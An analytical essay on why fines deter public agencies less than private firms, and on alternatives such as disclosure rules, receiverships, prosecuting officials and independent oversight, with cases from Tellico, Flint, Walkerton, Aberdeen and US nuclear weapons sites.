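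In an invented example, a private plant and a public plant can each comply with a rule for $2 million. If the private plant violates the rule, it faces a 30 per cent chance of a $5 million fine and expects to lose $1 million in market value. Its expected loss is 0.30 × $5 million + $1 million = $2.5 million, so it complies. The public plant faces a 24 per cent chance of the same fine and has no market value to lose, so its expected loss is 0.24 × $5 million = $1.2 million. It violates the rule because complying would take $2 million and also require raising rates, which would do political harm equivalent to another $0.5 million, for a total of $2.5 million.

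The table changes the public plant's situation in various ways.

| Change for the public plant | Cost of complying | Expected cost of violating | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.2 | No |
| Same chance of a fine as the private plant (30%) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| No political cost | 2.0 | 1.2 | No |
| Both of these changes | 2.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Fine doubled to 10 | 2.5 | 2.4 | No |
| Fine raised to 11 | 2.5 | 2.64 | Yes |
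| Chance of a fine raised to 55% | 2.5 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Grant of 1.4 towards the work | 1.1 | 1.2 | Yes |

Treating the two plants equally doesn't make the public one comply. It would break even on compliance only if the fine were about 10.4 or the chance of being fined were 50 per cent. The private plant would also violate the rule if it had no market value at stake, because the benefit of violating would be 2 and the expected loss 1.5. The model's treatment of market losses is weakest for utilities, which have no competitors for their customers and so can lose market value only through investors.

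The arithmetic also covers only one round of enforcement. If the regulator could fine the public plant every year, the expected fines would reach 3.6 after three years, more than the one-time compliance cost of 2.5. A mayor who expects to leave office in two years might still prefer to wait.

The same method applies to the regulator's choice. Suppose the regulator loses 1 if it tolerates the violation and 0.5 if it brings a case. If the operator wins its appeal, the regulator bears both losses. Against a private plant with a 10 per cent chance of winning, the expected loss from penalising is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the regulator brings the case. Against an agency with a 60 per cent chance, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the regulator tolerates the violation. Operators who see this will expect fewer fines and will have less to lose by violating.

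### Why the money hurts so little

A company's owners pay its fines out of their profits, but a city's residents pay its fines through taxes or water bills, even if they drank the bad water. A fine on the Army only moves money back to the Treasury, and it can't bankrupt the Army as it could a company.

Konisky and Teodoro's model assumes that a fine of a given size costs a firm and an agency the same, which seems to overstate how well fines deter agencies. If the managers of the invented public plant counted each dollar of a fine as only 40 cents, the fine would have to exceed $26 million to make them comply.

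The government in socialist Hungary kept rescuing state firms that lost money, through subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described such firms as having a "soft budget constraint". Their managers expect somebody to cover a shortfall, so they have less reason to avoid costs, including fines.

An American village usually can't count on anyone to cover its deficit. A fine strains its budget, but so does buying a treatment plant. A national agency, by contrast, can ask the legislature for more money. If it can easily get money for fines but has to fight for money for repairs, it will tend to pay the fines.

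Courts may also fine public bodies less. *Judicial policymaking in published and unpublished decisions* (Ringquist and Emmert, 1999) examined environmental cases that federal district courts concluded between 1974 and 1991, and found that the severity of a penalty depended on the case, the defendant, the judge's policy preferences and the surrounding politics. Konisky and Teodoro cite the study as evidence that government-owned violators received lower penalties. Judges have a legal reason to do this, because the Clean Water Act requires them to consider a penalty's economic impact on the violator.

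It is less clear that judges are responsible for the lower penalties. Mark Atlas, who criticised a related 1998 study by Ringquist, saw no basis for considering judges' effect on penalties. Ringquist disagreed in *The Need for Sound Judgment*, pointing out that judges' preferences are a standard predictor of court outcomes. Most such cases settle, though, so the lower penalties might partly reflect what government lawyers were willing to accept from a city.

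### Appealing to politicians: the Tellico Dam

TVA began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Local people and conservationists sued under the Endangered Species Act, which barred federal agencies from jeopardising a listed species. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that TVA could not fill the reservoir, although the dam was nearly finished.

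According to the summary of the Supreme Court's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), TVA repeatedly told the appropriations committees that the Endangered Species Act did not prohibit finishing the Tellico Dam, and Congress kept approving budgets that paid for the work. The Court did not accept that these votes had changed the law.

Congress then created a seven-member committee, mostly of cabinet rank, that could exempt a federal project from the Act. President Carter signed the change in November 1978, though he called the process unnecessary. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Dingle's *The Flooding of an American Canaan* quotes one member, the President's chief economist Charles Schultze, as saying that the project was 95 per cent complete and still not worth the cost of finishing. The committee had relied on figures from a TVA report.

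The dam's supporters went back to Congress. In June 1979 the House added an exemption for the dam to an energy and water funding bill, by voice vote and without debate, according to *Tellico Dam* (1979), a record of the votes by LCV, an environmental campaign group. In July the Senate voted 52 to 45 to remove the exemption, but the House insisted on it, and on 10 September the Senate gave way by 48 to 44. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-69* (1979) "authorized and directed" TVA to complete the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". Carter's administration had opposed the exemption, but he signed the bill rather than veto the other funding in it. TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

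The Supreme Court's order did at least as much as any fine could have, but it lasted only about fifteen months. Companies also get exemptions from legislators, but Congress already voted on TVA's budget each year, which gave TVA's allies a bill to attach the exemption to. By 1979 those allies, led by members of Congress from Tennessee, were pressing harder for the dam than TVA's own figures justified. A regulator choosing a penalty for an agency therefore has to consider both what the agency's managers want and who benefits from its project.

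### Courts, receivers and bans on new connections

Most alternatives to fines work by changing who makes the funding decisions. The cleanup of Boston Harbor involved several of them. In the early 1980s the Metropolitan District Commission, a state agency, was discharging poorly treated sewage into the harbour and depended on the state legislature for money to fix its plants. The neighbouring city of Quincy sued in 1982, and in late 1984 a state judge, Paul Garrity, banned large new users from connecting to the sewers.

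The ban would have stalled building in the area. A higher court lifted it within days, but Garrity threatened to put the sewer system into receivership, with a court-appointed manager replacing the people who ran it. In December the legislature created a new authority that could set its own rates and borrow. EPA then sued in federal court, and another judge put the new authority on a construction schedule. The work took until about 2000 and cost some $3.8 billion.

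The new authority made it much easier politically to raise rates, since legislators no longer had to vote for them. The ban on new sewer connections mattered because it led developers, who had not cared about the harbour, to lobby for fixing it. The Clean Water Act lets EPA or a state ask a court for such a ban when a public sewage works breaks its permit. The tool suits sewers well. Davies and Probst (2001) reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies were two-thirds of the major facilities in significant noncompliance with that Act. But a ban puts no pressure on a town where nobody is building, and it would not work on a weapons laboratory, which has no new customers to turn away.

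A judge can go further and put an agency into receivership. Garrity did this in 1980 to the Boston Housing Authority, one of Wilson and Rachal's examples. The receiver, Lewis Spence, ran it until 1984 and began rebuilding some of its worst estates. In November 2022, after Jackson, Mississippi, had lost reliable running water, a federal judge appointed an outside manager for the city's water system. Congress provided $600 million for repairs the following month.

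Neither case proves that receivership causes improvement. Judges take over only the worst bodies, which have the most room to recover, and in Jackson the new manager and the new money arrived at almost the same time. Receivership also takes decisions away from elected officials, and a judge could hardly impose it on the Navy.

A consent decree, the most common of these tools, keeps a judge involved for longer than a fine would, but it can last for decades. A federal court supervised Detroit's sewage works from 1977 to 2013. A decree that lasts this long may outlast several mayors and most of the staff who signed it, and the city may come to treat supervision as normal.

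### Money for the repair

A grant of 1.4 million is enough to make the invented plant comply, while a fine has to reach 10.4 million to have the same effect. Konisky and Teodoro list subsidies as one possible reform. Keiser and colleagues found that federal loans reduce drinking water pollution, which gives some support to subsidies.

One objection to grants is that a city expecting one has a reason to let its pipes decay until it qualifies, which is another case of the soft budget constraint. The money also has to be earmarked for the repair, or the council may spend it elsewhere. California's municipal utilities responded less to aid where elections were less competitive. A regulator can reduce the problem by combining the two tools, for instance by suspending a fine on condition that the city spends the same sum on the repair by a set date.

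### Compulsory publicity

Publicity has better statistical evidence behind it than the other alternatives. Since 1998, American community water systems have had to report their violations and contaminant levels to customers every year. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, smaller ones could print it in a newspaper, and those with 500 or fewer only had to provide it on request.

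Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the requirement to mail reports led the utilities subject to it to cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to a summary by the Transparency Policy Project.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with more than 46,000 water systems across the country, about half of them public. They matched systems that had to publish, mail or post their reports with similar ones that did not, and compared how violations changed after 1998. Disclosure reduced health violations by around a third, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. But the method of disclosure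 mattered much less than in Massachusetts, and mailing the report added no reliable benefit beyond having to produce one.

It is harder to be sure about the cause because every community system had to start reporting in the same year, so the estimate of the basic effect relies heavily on comparing violations before and after that year. The 1996 law that required the reports also created a federal loan fund for water systems, which may have prevented some violations. The researchers also could not check whether some utilities had learned to sample more cleverly, as earlier work in Massachusetts had found. They limited the study to health violations partly because states correctly reported only about 16 per cent of monitoring violations to EPA, compared with 76 per cent of health violations.

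The reduction was about the same in rich and poor areas, and in areas with different politics, so angry customers or voters probably weren't the main cause. Baker and colleagues think utilities more likely learned something from having to measure and write down their own performance, though the researchers had no data on what individual utilities changed. If they are right, publicity should help most where managers don't know about the problem, and less where an agency knows what it is doing wrong and has decided to continue.

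In June 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began a two-year trial in which it would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases and rely more on warnings, published reprimands and enforcement notices. The Commissioner, John Edwards, argued that fines punish the victims of a data breach twice by cutting their public services. Fines on public bodies during the trial totalled £1.2 million but could have reached £23.2 million under the old approach, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*. Civil Service World's *ICO to continue 'minimal-fine regime' for public-sector bodies* reported that the office publicly reprimanded about 60 public bodies.

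Edwards conceded that the trial was not a "straightforward success or failure", but he kept the approach. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) gives Scotland as an example of progress, although slightly fewer than half of local authorities there reached at least 90 per cent compliance with people's requests to see their own data. The office was evaluating its own policy and had no comparable group of public bodies that still faced the old fines. Computer Weekly reported that the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, objected that the office was issuing reprimands for clearly harmful practices and asked it to use fines and enforcement notices where necessary.

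The UK Information Commissioner's Office still used fines for grave cases. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for a data breach that put officers' lives at risk.

### When a fine gets a council's attention

The best reply to this pessimism is that a fine can work without hurting financially. It can put a neglected water plant on the front page and give the mayor's opponents something to campaign on. It can also help a manager who has been asking for money for years, because the council can blame the regulator for higher bills. In the invented example, suppose that the prospect of a fine removes the political damage from raising rates, and that violating now brings embarrassment equal to a loss of 1. The public plant then loses 2 by complying and 2.2 by violating, so it complies even though the fine and its probability haven't changed.

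Konisky and Teodoro's data can't show whether this happens often. Water utilities that regulators had acted against had about twice the rate of health violations the following year, but regulators pick the worst utilities to act against, so the higher rate doesn't mean that enforcement made them worse.

Yonkers, New York, is a clearer case, though it concerned housing rather than safety. In August 1988 a federal judge held the city in contempt because its council would not pass an ordinance that a desegregation decree required. He fined the city $100 on the first day and doubled the fine daily, and an appeals court capped it at $1 million a day. He also fined the council members who had voted no, but the Supreme Court suspended those fines on 1 September. The council passed the ordinance eight days later, as the city's fine approached the cap.

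Unlike an ordinary penalty, the Yonkers fine was certain, it grew quickly enough to threaten the city's services, and the council could end it with one vote. Most regulators can't impose such a fine without a judge, and judges rarely go that far. Against a federal agency, a state would also need a waiver that covers coercive fines. But where a court can impose such a fine, it may not matter much that the money is public, because the council has to explain every day why it is still paying.

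## Prosecuting individual officials

Proposals to prosecute officials rest on the same idea as the fines on individual council members in Yonkers, which the members would have had to pay themselves. A water manager or a colonel can go to prison, but neither personally pays a fine imposed on his city or the Army.

Sovereign immunity doesn't cover the people who work for a government, so a prosecutor may be able to charge an Army engineer even when nobody can charge the Army. The Justice Department's objection to suits between agencies also doesn't apply when the defendant is a person.

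It is hard to connect one person to a failure that involved many. A prosecutor has to show that the safety duty was the defendant's own, and usually that the defendant knew of the danger or was grossly negligent, meaning careless far beyond an ordinary mistake. For manslaughter, the prosecutor must also prove that the failure caused a particular death. Some offences cover dangerous conduct whether or not it hurts anyone, and these are much easier to prove.

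### Three engineers at Aberdeen Proving Ground

The leading American case is of that easier kind. William Dee, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp were civilian engineers who developed chemical weapons for the Army at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Gepp ran a laboratory building called the Pilot Plant, and Dee and Lentz were his superiors. The base had a permit under RCRA to store hazardous waste in three areas, which did not include the Pilot Plant or an older laboratory that had closed in 1978.

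Inspectors and employees warned the three men for years, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Dee* (4th Cir. 1990). In May 1983 a safety inspector told Lentz and Gepp that the Pilot Plant's roof might collapse and that they should move their stock of dimethyl polysulfide, an ingredient for a cancelled weapon. They did nothing, and four months later a corner of the building fell in and crushed several drums. The chemical ran into the floor drains. Gepp and Lentz also had staff empty drums of hazardous waste onto the ground. When the centre's commander halted work in 1986, some of the chemicals were too unstable to move, and the clean-up crew had to detonate them.

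A jury convicted all three in 1989, Gepp and Lentz on three counts each and Dee on one. On appeal they argued that RCRA's penalties apply only to a "person", that a federal agency is not one, and that they shared the agency's immunity as its employees. The court rejected this because the Act's definition of "person" begins with "an individual", and prosecutors had charged the men as individuals.

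The engineers also said they hadn't known that their conduct was a crime or that the law listed these chemicals as hazardous waste. The appeal judges held that the prosecution didn't have to prove they knew either of these things, but did have to prove they knew the chemicals were dangerous. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that knowing they were chemicals was enough, but the appeal judges let the verdict stand because the evidence that the men knew of the danger was overwhelming.

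Lentz and Dee also argued that they could not "inherit an environmental crime", because the chemicals were already in the older laboratory when they became responsible for it in 1981. The judges replied that the two men were guilty only of their own failure to act once they were in charge. Dee had testified that he did not consider cleaning up the building a priority.

The sentences were light. The trial judge suspended them and put each man on probation for three years, with 1,000 hours of community service. The evidence was also unusually strong, because written Army rules made the three men responsible for waste in their departments, they admitted knowing those rules, and the warnings were on record. To comply, they only had to fill in a card and let another unit on the base collect the drums. A manager who had asked for a new treatment plant and not got the money would have been much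 harder to convict.

### Immunity and orders from above

American officials have broad protection from private lawsuits over their work, but very little from criminal charges. The main exception is the president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. The people who carry out a president's instructions have no such immunity, though the president can pardon them for federal crimes.

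An order from a superior does not excuse a crime in English law, and it rarely helps an American civilian defendant. Such an order might still persuade a jury that the defendant acted in good faith. French law excuses an official who obeys a lawful superior unless the act was manifestly illegal. The Aberdeen engineers could not have used this defence anywhere, because they had been ordered to comply with the law.

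A federal officer has a stronger defence when the prosecutor works for a state. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law, and the Supreme Court held in *Cunningham v. Neagle* (1890) that this can make federal officers immune from state prosecution. California had arrested David Neagle, a federal marshal, for killing a man who attacked the Supreme Court justice he was guarding. The Court upheld his release. The immunity now applies if federal law authorised the officer's actions and the officer did no more than was necessary and proper.

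That immunity has limits. After FBI sniper Lon Horiuchi shot and killed an unarmed woman at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, in 1992, a county prosecutor charged him with involuntary manslaughter. A federal appeals court ruled 6–5 in 2001 that the case could continue because the two sides disputed whether he had acted reasonably. A newly elected prosecutor then dropped the case, and the court withdrew its ruling.

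States have clearer authority to prosecute federal employees over hazardous waste than over a shooting. When Congress let states fine federal sites under RCRA in 1992, it also made federal employees, but not their agencies, subject to criminal penalties under state hazardous-waste laws. An engineer charged under those laws could therefore hardly claim that federal law authorised his conduct. He could probably have the case moved to a federal court, but the state would still prosecute it, and the President cannot pardon a state crime.

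### Rocky Flats: a guilty company and no guilty people

In June 1989, the FBI and EPA raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned the plant and a private contractor, Rockwell International, ran it. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million, but no individual faced charges.

The grand jury, the panel of citizens that had heard the evidence for more than two years, wanted to indict people at both Rockwell and the Energy Department, but the US attorney refused. Prosecutors had concluded that the department's culture had led to many of the violations, and a House subcommittee later criticised them for letting that culture protect individuals from prosecution.

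The prosecutors' worry was reasonable, because Rockwell's managers could have told a jury that the government knew what they were doing and paid them bonuses for meeting production targets. This isn't formally a defence of superior orders, but it might have had the same effect on jurors. The Aberdeen engineers had ignored their employer's rules, whereas at Rocky Flats the employer's priorities were part of the problem. Prosecuting individuals therefore seems to work best against people who defy their agency, and worst where the agency itself is at fault. The Brecon Beacons judge reached a similar conclusion when he dismissed the charges against two men over failures that were systemic.

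### Walkerton

In May 2000, heavy rain washed cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people in Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. Stan Koebel managed the town's public utility, and his brother Frank was the foreman. A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor found that for years the utility's staff had added too little chlorine and falsified records of chlorine readings and sample locations.

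Prosecutors charged the brothers in 2003 with endangering the public, forgery and breach of trust. In late 2004 both pleaded guilty to a single offence, common nuisance. In Canadian law this covers someone who endangers public health by failing in a legal duty, so prosecutors did not have to prove that better chlorination would have saved any particular victim. Stan received a year in jail and Frank nine months of house arrest.

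O'Connor also blamed the province. Its inspectors had missed the utility's bad practices, and budget cuts had made the Environment Ministry less likely to find them. The province had also licensed both brothers on the strength of their experience, without a course or an exam. No provincial official faced charges. A prosecutor can point to a false entry in Frank Koebel's handwriting, but it is harder to hold one person responsible for a budget cut that made an inspection less thorough.

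### Flint

Michigan prosecutors charged senior officials over the city of Flint, where a change of water source in 2014 exposed residents to lead, but secured no lasting convictions. From 2016, a first team charged 15 state and city officials. Seven of them, all below the top of their organisations, pleaded no contest to misdemeanours that courts later wiped from their records.

The most serious charges were against Nicolas Lyon, the head of the state health department, over deaths from Legionnaires' disease, a kind of pneumonia caught from contaminated water droplets. In August 2018, after months of testimony in open court, a judge ordered him to stand trial on two counts of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors argued that he had known of the outbreak and failed to warn the public. To win, they would in effect have had to show that each victim would have lived if he had given a warning.

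No jury heard the case. Dana Nessel became attorney general in 2019, and her team dropped the remaining charges that June, saying that the first team had failed to collect all the evidence. Her team then started again with a one-man grand jury, a Michigan procedure in which a single judge hears evidence in secret. The judge indicted nine people in January 2021. Lyon faced nine counts of manslaughter, and the former governor, Rick Snyder, faced two misdemeanour counts of wilful neglect of duty, as MIRS noted in *1-Judge Grand Jury Can't Issue Indictments; State Vows Continued Prosecution*. Other charges included perjury, extortion and misconduct in office.

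Three of the defendants challenged the procedure, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them in *People v Peeler* (2022). The court held that the 1917 statutes behind the one-man grand jury let a judge investigate, summon witnesses and issue arrest warrants, but not issue indictments. The legislature had given judges that last power in 1949 and later repealed it. The court also held that people charged this way are entitled to a preliminary examination, a public hearing where they can challenge the evidence before any trial. The defendants still did not know what evidence had persuaded the judge to charge them.

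Michigan had adopted the one-man grand jury partly because ordinary methods were failing against corrupt officials. Kym Worthy, who helped lead the Flint team, defended it in the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office's *Prosecutor Worthy's Statement on the MSC Ruling on One-Man Grand Jury* (2022) as a way to protect murder witnesses who feared for their lives. Protecting witnesses is a good reason for secrecy in a gang case, but a much weaker one when the witnesses are civil servants.

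The prosecutors asked to hold the missing hearings, but the judge in charge of seven defendants' cases ruled that no valid charges remained and dismissed the cases in October 2022. Another judge dismissed Snyder's case in December, according to the State Impact Center's *Michigan AG Sought to Hold Officials Implicated in Flint Water Crisis Investigation*. By then, Michigan's six-year limit on prosecuting most crimes had expired for much of what officials did in 2014 and 2015. The state's highest court refused the last appeal on 31 October 2023, and the Flint Water Prosecution Team (2023) conceded that this effectively ended the prosecutions.

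*Michigan High Court Refuses To Hear Flint Felony Case Against Former Governor* (Mealey's, 2023) quotes the team's complaint that it had never been able to present "a single item of evidence in open court". That was true only of the second round, and it resulted from the team's own choice. The first team had already got Lyon past a public hearing. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that officials are impossible to convict. It does show how vulnerable these cases are to changes of prosecutor and to procedural mistakes, since senior defendants have good lawyers who will find the mistakes.

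### France and its 2000 reform

French courts have convicted officials more readily over accidents. Victims can open a criminal case by complaining to an investigating judge, even if the prosecutor does not want to pursue it. The French state cannot be a criminal defendant, so these cases are brought against individuals. Until 2000, an official could be convicted of involuntary homicide for ordinary negligence, even if it was only indirectly linked to the death. Mayors protested that they risked a criminal record over any unsafe playground or flooded road.

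France's Fauchon law of 10 July 2000, named after the senator who proposed it, distinguishes between direct and indirect causes of harm. Someone who causes harm directly, such as a driver who runs somebody over, is still liable for ordinary negligence. A person who only helped create the dangerous situation, or failed to prevent it, is now guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by law or regulation, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk that the person could not have been unaware of. Companies and other organisations remain liable for ordinary negligence even when they cause harm indirectly.

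Officials still go on trial under the new rule. In February 2010 a storm surge drowned 29 people in La Faute-sur-Mer, a village on the Atlantic coast where the council had allowed houses on low-lying land. The mayor, René Marratier, knew of the flood risk but had not told residents. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2014. In 2016 an appeal court reduced this to a suspended two-year term and banned him from public office for life.

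France's reputation for prosecuting officials is less accurate for those in higher positions. A special court, most of whose judges are members of parliament, tries ministers for their official acts. In 1999 it tried three former ministers over HIV-contaminated blood and convicted one, but did not punish him. In January 2023 France's highest court annulled a formal accusation that a former health minister, Agnès Buzyn, had endangered lives during the Covid pandemic, because no law had placed a sufficiently specific duty on her.

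### Deterrence and its side effects

No study appears to have measured whether prosecuting officials makes public bodies safer, so the argument rests on related evidence. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and officials are unlikely to be prosecuted. But an official with a career and a pension to lose may fear even a remote chance of trial. Army lawyers used the Aberdeen case to warn commanders for years, which suggests that it worried some people in the Army.

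The Walkerton outbreak is the best evidence on whether fear of blame leads officials to conceal problems. Stan Koebel learned on 17 May 2000 that the town's water was contaminated, and he withheld the results from the local health unit for days, apparently to hide his chlorination practices. O'Connor estimated that prompt disclosure would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, though probably none of the deaths. Fear of blame made the outbreak worse, but weaker penalties might not have led Koebel to disclose the results, since he stood to lose his job anyway.

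Denmark took the opposite approach in aviation in 2001, when it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, except for gross negligence or deliberate harm. The air traffic service received nearly a thousand reports in the first year, far more than before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone cannot explain the increase.

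Defensive administration is harder to see. Doctors are the best-studied parallel. In a 2003 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93 per cent of 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields prone to lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. But doctors who resent lawsuits have a reason to exaggerate, and they faced damages rather than prison. The French mayors made the same kind of claim, with less data to support it.

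The worry about junior staff is better supported, though "junior" isn't quite the right word. Dee, the most senior of the Aberdeen defendants, was guilty on one count and Gepp on three. In the Flint cases, only middle-ranking officials took plea deals. The convicted heads of organisations ran a small town's utility and a village council, where the person who makes the decisions also sees the warnings. In a large agency, one person receives the warnings and another controls the budget, and neither may know enough to be guilty.

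### Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill

The British government has proposed punishing concealment directly through its Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters and that police then blamed on the fans. It would create a duty of candour, which is a duty to volunteer relevant information to inquiries and inquests and to help them fully. It would also replace the common-law offence of misconduct in public office. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe four offences.

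| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty of candour | The official meant to impede an inquiry or, in some cases, was reckless about it | 2 years |
| Misleading the public | The official misled the public intentionally or recklessly, through significant or repeated dishonesty | 2 years |
| Seriously improper acts | The official used public office to gain a benefit or harm someone, in a way a reasonable person would find seriously improper | 10 years |
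| Breach of duty to prevent death or serious injury | The official intentionally or recklessly caused death or serious injury, or a significant risk of either | 14 years |

The last offence does not require anyone to have been hurt, so prosecutors would avoid the problem of proving causation that Lyon's prosecutors would have faced. Its other conditions are strict. The official's job must include a duty to protect people, as a soldier's or firefighter's does, and a judge decides whether it does. The conduct must fall far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and honest mistakes are not covered. A finance director who refused to pay for a repair would probably not be liable, because protecting lives is not part of that job. The ministry says it does not intend to criminalise more than the old offence did.

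When a jury decides whether misleading the public was seriously improper, it counts in a junior employee's favour that a manager told them to do it. The head of a public authority must take reasonable steps to make the whole body comply with the duty of candour. No one can bring a case for either of the two more serious offences without prosecutors' consent, so victims cannot start a case on their own, as they can in France.

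The duty of candour would at first apply only to inquiries and coroners' investigations, so an HSE inspector investigating an accident could not rely on it unless ministers extended it by regulation. The duty would cover some contractors. Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) records a question from Baroness Jones, a Green peer, challenging the exclusion of MPs and peers from the offence of misleading the public.

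The intelligence services delayed the bill for months. Under a compromise, their staff pass secret information to the head of their service, who must give it to the inquiry unless the service applies for restrictions or asks a minister to set up a statutory inquiry instead. The Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the Lords to approve it within weeks. The Lords debated its principles on 1 September. According to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, the bill was still in the Lords on 26 November.

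## Separating the regulator from the operator at US nuclear weapons sites

Rocky Flats, which the FBI raided in 1989, was one of about 16 major sites where the United States made nuclear weapons. For more than forty years, the agency that owned these sites also set their safety rules and judged whether its contractors followed them. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, attributes this arrangement to the secrecy and urgency of the arms race, which made it acceptable to put production ahead of safety.

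### One agency for both jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. The AEC owned the weapons plants and hired companies such as General Electric and Du Pont to run them. It wrote its safety standards into their contracts and checked compliance itself.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and licensing the reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the AEC's own safety researchers, complained that its enthusiasm for new reactors made it a lenient regulator. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the agency. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the weapons plants went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

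The complaints had been about commercial reactors, and the 1974 Act dealt with those. The AEC had never needed a licence for its own plants, so the NRC inherited no authority over them. Congress let the NRC license only a few government facilities, such as demonstration power reactors and long-term stores for high-level waste. Defence officials would also have resisted giving a civilian commission the power to stop plutonium production. Unlike commercial reactors, Hanford's N Reactor, which made plutonium and supplied steam to a power station, therefore had no outside regulator.

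### Hanford and Fernald

Hanford, in Washington state, made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons, according to Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. About 56 million gallons of radioactive waste remain there, most of it in 177 underground tanks, and around a third of the tanks may have leaked. The operators also poured hundreds of billions of gallons of less radioactive liquid into the ground.

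Hanford's chimneys released roughly 730,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957, compared with about 20 curies in the Three Mile Island accident. Iodine-131 settles on pasture, gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released some 8,000 curies in a military experiment called the Green Run. People living nearby learned of it in 1986, when the Energy Department published 19,000 pages of old records.

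A government-funded study later estimated thyroid doses for 3,440 people who were born near Hanford in the 1940s. The average was 174 milligray and the highest about 2,800, compared with about 1 milligray a year from natural background radiation. The researchers found no more thyroid disease among people with higher doses. But they had to estimate the doses partly from families' memories of how much milk the children drank decades earlier, so they could have missed a modest effect.

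Hanford's workers also fell ill. Washington state approved 75 per cent of the 102 compensation claims they filed between 2023 and mid-2026, and the department appealed all but seven of those decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened*. Since 2018, workers have won nearly nine in ten appeals against approved claims.

Fernald, near Cincinnati, made uranium metal from 1951 to 1989. A reconstruction for the federal Centers for Disease Control estimated that the plant released about 310,000 kilograms of uranium into the air and 99,000 into water. The department knew by 1981 that uranium had reached private wells, but the families who drank from them found out roughly three years later. The Centers estimated that the plant would cause about 85 extra lung cancer deaths among people living within ten kilometres, with a plausible range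 of 25 to 309. Most of the risk came from radon, a gas that leaked from silos of ore waste.

Fernald's clean-up cost $4.4 billion and finished in 2006, except for groundwater treatment. In 2025 the department estimated that Hanford's clean-up would cost another $364 billion to $589 billion. It spends nearly $3 billion a year there, according to Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*.

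Self-regulation can't explain all of this damage. At West Valley, New York, a private company reprocessed nuclear fuel from 1966 to 1972 under an AEC licence. It left about 600,000 gallons of high-level waste, and the clean-up has cost the government more than $3 billion. Reprocessing was polluting whoever did it, and the AEC, the outside regulator at West Valley, wanted the industry to grow. Self-regulation better explains the delay in telling the public, because nobody outside the department had the right to see the readings from Fernald's wells or Hanford's chimneys.

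### What changed in the 1980s

In 1983 the Department of Energy disclosed that Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Two environmental groups sued. RCRA, the federal hazardous-waste law, does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and the department argued that this exempted Y-12. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge in Tennessee disagreed and held that Y-12 needed a hazardous-waste permit like any other plant.

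The case was a citizen suit, but the states gained most from it, because many of them ran the hazardous-waste programme that now covered the weapons plants. In 1987 the department accepted that RCRA also covers the chemical part of waste that is both toxic and radioactive, including the waste in Hanford's tanks. States still could not fine a federal site for past violations until 1992, when Congress overrode *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, a case about Fernald.

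Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay for any nuclear accident a weapons contractor caused, which left contractors with little financial reason to be careful. In 1988 Congress kept that promise but let the Department of Energy fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each breach of its nuclear safety rules. The fines applied only to breaches of formal regulations, and the department did not adopt the first of these until 1993. Congress also exempted several non-profit contractors by name, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. A 2005 law ended the exemption for new contracts.

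The department also built up its internal oversight, creating a senior post for environment, safety and health in 1985. In 1989 a new Energy Secretary, the retired admiral James Watkins, began sending "tiger teams" of inspectors to every major site, and they found thousands of deficiencies. But the inspectors worked for a Secretary who also had to produce weapons, and later secretaries could reorganise the oversight office as they liked, as they did in 2006 and 2014.

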